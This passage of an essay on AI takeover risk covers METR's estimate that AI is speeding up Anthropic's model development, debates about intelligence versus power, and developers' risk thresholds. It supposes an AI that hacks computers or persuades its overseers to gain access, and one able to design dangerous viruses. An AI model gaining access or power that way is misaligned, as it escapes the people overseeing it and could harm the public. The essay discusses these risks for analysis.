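METR tried to measure this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR's best estimate was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the data were consistent with anything from 1.5 to 2.8 times.

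METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and concludes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

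This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun, and at least for now it counts against Thorstad's expectation that growth in such an ability will slow. But his criticism of the Turing example also applies here, because one year of acceleration does not show what will happen after ten more rounds of improvement. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

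Research also includes work without clear answers. Researchers write code, run experiments, interpret results and decide what to try next, so "AI research ability" is itself a combination of several abilities. An AI that is excellent at coding can make human researchers much faster even if it rarely has a good idea of its own. When Epoch AI tried models on its own research tasks, the models reused existing ideas.

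Chalmers removed general intelligence from the argument, but it still matters whether the abilities that make up G rise together. If AI systems keep getting better at engineering but not at choosing ideas, progress will be limited by the people who choose them. If the skills improve together, as scores on most benchmarks have, the acceleration METR reported could continue after people stop contributing.

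### Intelligence and power

Even a successful loop produces only abilities, and a takeover requires power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. Instead of using a single number, he listed six kinds of task: hacking, persuading and manipulating people, inventing technology, making money, planning strategy, and improving its own intelligence. A system far better than people at one of these could use it to acquire the others. For instance, a system that excelled at hacking could steal money and pay people to build what it needs.

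Thorstad mentions the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's shorter and more mundane list, which includes hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown in enough detail how these could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. He says even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that, so evidence that an AI could cause a financial crisis or misfire a missile is not enough.

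In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today can do far more than people could ten thousand years ago because of their tools and institutions, not because their brains are better. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to limit the power of AI systems, however capable the systems are, by restricting their access, monitoring them and building in ways to shut them down. They expect companies to give systems control over important matters only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones. Pinker argued similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the disaster stories require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

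Hanson pointed out in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) that firms, cities and nations are already more powerful and, in his view, smarter than any individual, yet none has destroyed the world. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of them in check. Hanson saw no reason why these should fail with AI, unless one system suddenly became more powerful than everyone else put together.

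These are good reasons not to treat a high score as a measure of danger. But some of the abilities on Bostrom's list are ways of getting access. A system that can hack doesn't need its owner's permission to use other computers, and one that is persuasive enough may be able to obtain permission, like Vinge's prisoner with the slow-thinking guards. Firms and governments also depend on the cooperation of many people, who can refuse orders or talk to the press. An organisation made up mostly of AI systems would depend less on human cooperation. Whether institutions would withstand an attack depends on how much better the attacker is at particular tasks than its defenders, who will have AI as well, and we can compare those abilities without an overall ranking of minds.

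### Dangerous before it looks human-level

Giving up the single scale can make the danger harder to see. Suppose people score 50 on each of five abilities, and an AI scores as follows:

| Ability | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 50 | 90 |
| Designing AI systems | 50 | 70 |
| Persuasion | 50 | 40 |
| Understanding everyday situations | 50 | 20 |
| Controlling a robot | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 50 | 46 |

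The AI's average score is slightly below the human level of 50, but it is far better than people at breaking into computers and better at building its own successors. Anyone waiting for the average to pass 50 would start worrying too late. Chalmers similarly observed that the loop could in principle begin with a system far below people in overall intelligence, as long as it could design better systems.

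The same unevenness can protect people. An AI may be able to design a dangerous virus but not run the laboratory needed to make it, or it may break into a bank and then make an obvious mistake that exposes it. These weaknesses protect people only while they last, and only if no person makes up for them. A criminal could supply the common sense and physical work that the AI in the table lacks.

### Which risks people look for

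Oldenburg and colleagues argue that views about intelligence affect which dangers AI researchers study. They say that people who hold something like the single-scale view tend to worry about superintelligence, look for general methods of controlling AI, and favour laws that apply to the most capable models whatever their use. People who hold the many-abilities view tend to worry about harms in particular fields, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation. They favour separate safeguards for medicine, driving or education, as Pinker also advises.

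The evidence comes from published arguments, not a survey of researchers, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. Oldenburg and colleagues also mention researchers who take both kinds of risk seriously. If Chalmers is right, that combination is consistent, and someone who thinks intelligence is a loose bundle of skills has no logical reason to dismiss AI takeover. People's views of intelligence and of risk are probably linked by habit, since those who picture a single rising line ask when it will cross the human level, while those who picture separate tools ask what each tool is for.

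The European Union's AI Act already mixes the two approaches. Oldenburg and colleagues cite it as an example of regulating by use, because it sorts many systems into levels of risk according to where people deploy them. But it also has rules for general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The leading developers do not use a single score to decide when a model is dangerous, though some of them talk freely about intelligence as a quantity. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons alone. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. In November it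 judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons.

Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.
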